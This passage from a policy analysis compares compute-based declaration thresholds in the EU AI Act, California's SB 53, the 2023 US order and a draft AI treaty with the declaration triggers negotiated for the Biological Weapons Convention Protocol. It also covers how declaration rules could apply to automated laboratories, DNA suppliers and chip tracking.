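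Nobody seems to have counted the clusters above this size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. If those 3.36 million were all in groups of 17 H100s or similar chips, there would be nearly 200,000 clusters to declare. The real number must be far lower, because many of the chips will be in larger groups, but it can't be worked out from these totals. Like most of the Protocol's negotiators, the treaty's drafters do not know how many sites their trigger would cover.

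Scher and colleagues also describe a staged alternative. States would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. Staging would give inspectors time to build up their staff, but it would also give governments more time to hide small clusters. It is probably better as a first agreement, because states would learn how many clusters there are before committing to the lowest threshold.

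Drafters would also have to decide what counts as one cluster. Epoch AI generally groups buildings with the same owner or operator if they are less than 10 kilometres apart. The 2023 order counted only machines in a single data centre, so it might have treated such a group of buildings as several clusters. The treaty draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, have fast enough connections or work jointly on a task. That wording makes it harder to avoid a declaration by dividing chips between buildings, a problem the Protocol's definition of a facility never fully solved.

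### What a compute trigger misses

Supporters of compute thresholds accept that computation is only a rough guide to danger. Kumar and Manning, citing work by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, describe a threshold as a first filter that picks out models for closer study. Thresholds are useful for this because compute is easy to measure and tends to rise with a model's ability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can predict this confidently before training. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for thresholds to work well.

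Hooker's objection is strongest for efficient models. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that California's threshold would not cover DeepSeek's latest models either, although US government tests had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American ones. As methods improve, developers can get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models each year, even while it covers more models in total.

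Compute thresholds can also miss fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further. SB 53 counts fine-tuning compute toward a model's total, which helps when one company does all the training. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies another's model as a new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than most companies could afford. The treaty draft would ban further training above 10²³ FLOP, a limit more than 100 times lower.

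Developers can also spread training across several sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart give the example of separate clusters of 5,000 chips, each needing about 6 megawatts. Around 500 data centres of all kinds already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a cluster of this size would not stand out. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should track chips instead of data centres.

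A training threshold does not measure how much a developer uses a model after training it. Kumar and Manning assume that 60 per cent of AI computation in 2025 and 2026 goes to work other than training released models, such as running models and experiments. A company could therefore run thousands of copies of a model to do AI research without having anything more to declare. California's November recommendations would address this separately by requiring transparency about automated AI research.

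The table applies the rules to four invented cases.

| Case | EU AI Act | SB 53 | 2023 US order | Treaty draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New general model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Only if the Commission designates it | No | No | Yes, and banned |
| Company fine-tunes another's model of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using 5 × 10²² | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cluster of 12,000 H100s that only runs existing models | No | No | No | Yes |
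| New DNA model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Probably not | No | Yes | Yes, and banned without an exemption |

The treaty draft's thresholds are low enough to cover all four cases, but they would also cover a great deal of harmless work.

### Whether combining conditions would help

The Protocol's negotiators combined conditions with "and" because single triggers caught too many sites. The current AI thresholds already produce short lists that omit some models that matter, and adding another required condition would shorten them further. California's revenue test, for example, exempts a well-funded start-up or a state laboratory that sells nothing from the heaviest duties, even if its model is as capable as those of the largest companies.

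Combining conditions with "or" would work better for general models. A developer could have to declare a model if it exceeded a compute threshold or if tests showed certain dangerous abilities. The EU comes close to this, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers therefore have a clear rule to follow, and the Commission can still deal with exceptions. However, the Commission can only designate models it knows about, so this arrangement works poorly for models that a company keeps to itself.

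Requiring two conditions together remains useful where a threshold is very low. The biological rule in the 2023 order in effect did this by combining a small amount of compute with a particular type of data. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none, so a threshold at that level would have missed the whole field. The order's lower threshold would have caught some well-known models, including Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute that used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the order did not define how much biological data made a model "primarily" biological, and a general model that had also learned a lot of biology could have fallen outside the rule.

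### Automated laboratories and DNA suppliers

A biological design stays on a computer until somebody makes the DNA and tests it. An automated laboratory uses robots to carry out experiments from written instructions. Some, often called cloud laboratories, do this for customers who send instructions over the internet and may never visit. Under most proposals for overseeing these laboratories, operators would check customers and orders, so any declaration trigger has to be inferred from the experience of negotiating the Protocol.

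Automation alone would be a poor trigger. Hospitals use robots to process blood samples and drug companies use them to test compounds, so governments would have to declare many sites with little relevance to weapons. Remote operation for outside customers would be a narrower trigger, and easier to apply because a company that sells the service has to advertise it. It would miss an automated laboratory that a defence ministry kept for its own use, although the composite text's defence trigger might have covered that.

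A trigger that required both automation and work on listed agents would produce a more relevant list of facilities, but it would add little to the Protocol's rules, because the composite text's rule for listed agents would have applied whether a person or a robot did the work. It would be better to make remote service a stand-alone trigger and ask about automation on the form for every other declared laboratory. Governments would then learn which laboratories used automation with dangerous organisms without having to register every hospital robot.

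The Protocol's definition of a facility also did not cover the case of a customer directing a remote laboratory's experiments from another country. If only the host state made a declaration, the customer's government could have a substantial research programme abroad and report nothing. The declaration form would need to show how much work the laboratory did for foreign customers, even if their names stayed confidential.

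Companies that make DNA to order are easier to define because the product can be the trigger, as with antibiotics or vaccines. A declaration could include the company's location, its approximate output and whether it screens orders, but would not need to include customers' sequences, which may be valuable secrets. The main difficulty is benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. Requiring every owner to declare would cover many ordinary university departments, so requiring the manufacturers to declare and keep sales records would be more practical. The American screening framework of 2024 similarly covered both DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop equipment.

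A register of DNA suppliers would be less useful than screening, because a list of companies contains no information about particular orders. Other governments could still use the register to see which suppliers did not screen.

### Chips and cultures

Chips, unlike cultures, cannot multiply, which makes AI computing better suited to declarations than biology in one important respect. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre and compare the totals with governments' declarations. No similar bottleneck exists for fermenters or growth medium, which ordinary industries use all over the world.

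The advantage is greatest for large clusters and for chips made after tracking begins. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden existing chips to fail first as the number needed for a violation falls, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings. Epoch AI had identified facilities housing only 15 per cent of frontier chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Unlike a chip, a trained model can be copied, much as a microbial culture can. Anyone with the file can run it elsewhere, so declaring the cluster that trained it would not show where the copies went.

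The laws also have different priorities from the Protocol. The Protocol's negotiators put military programmes near the top of their list, while the EU's Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 regulates developers mainly to protect the public and was not meant to reassure foreign governments. A treaty that adopted either law's threshold without covering government projects would miss some of the clusters other states most want to know about. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this by covering every large enough cluster in a state's jurisdiction, but that is also one reason governments would find it hard to accept.

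Compute thresholds go out of date much faster than the Protocol's would have, because computing capacity grows quickly while the volume of a 100-litre fermenter is fixed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the leading data centres of mid-2024 at 100,000 H100-equivalents and the most powerful one of 2026 at 1.4 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued for five years, the usual interval between the Convention's review conferences, the record would grow 64-fold.

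A threshold for AI therefore needs a quick amendment procedure. Starting in 2027, California's technology department must report every year on whether to update the state's definitions. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed organisation change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days without approval from the treaty's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China.
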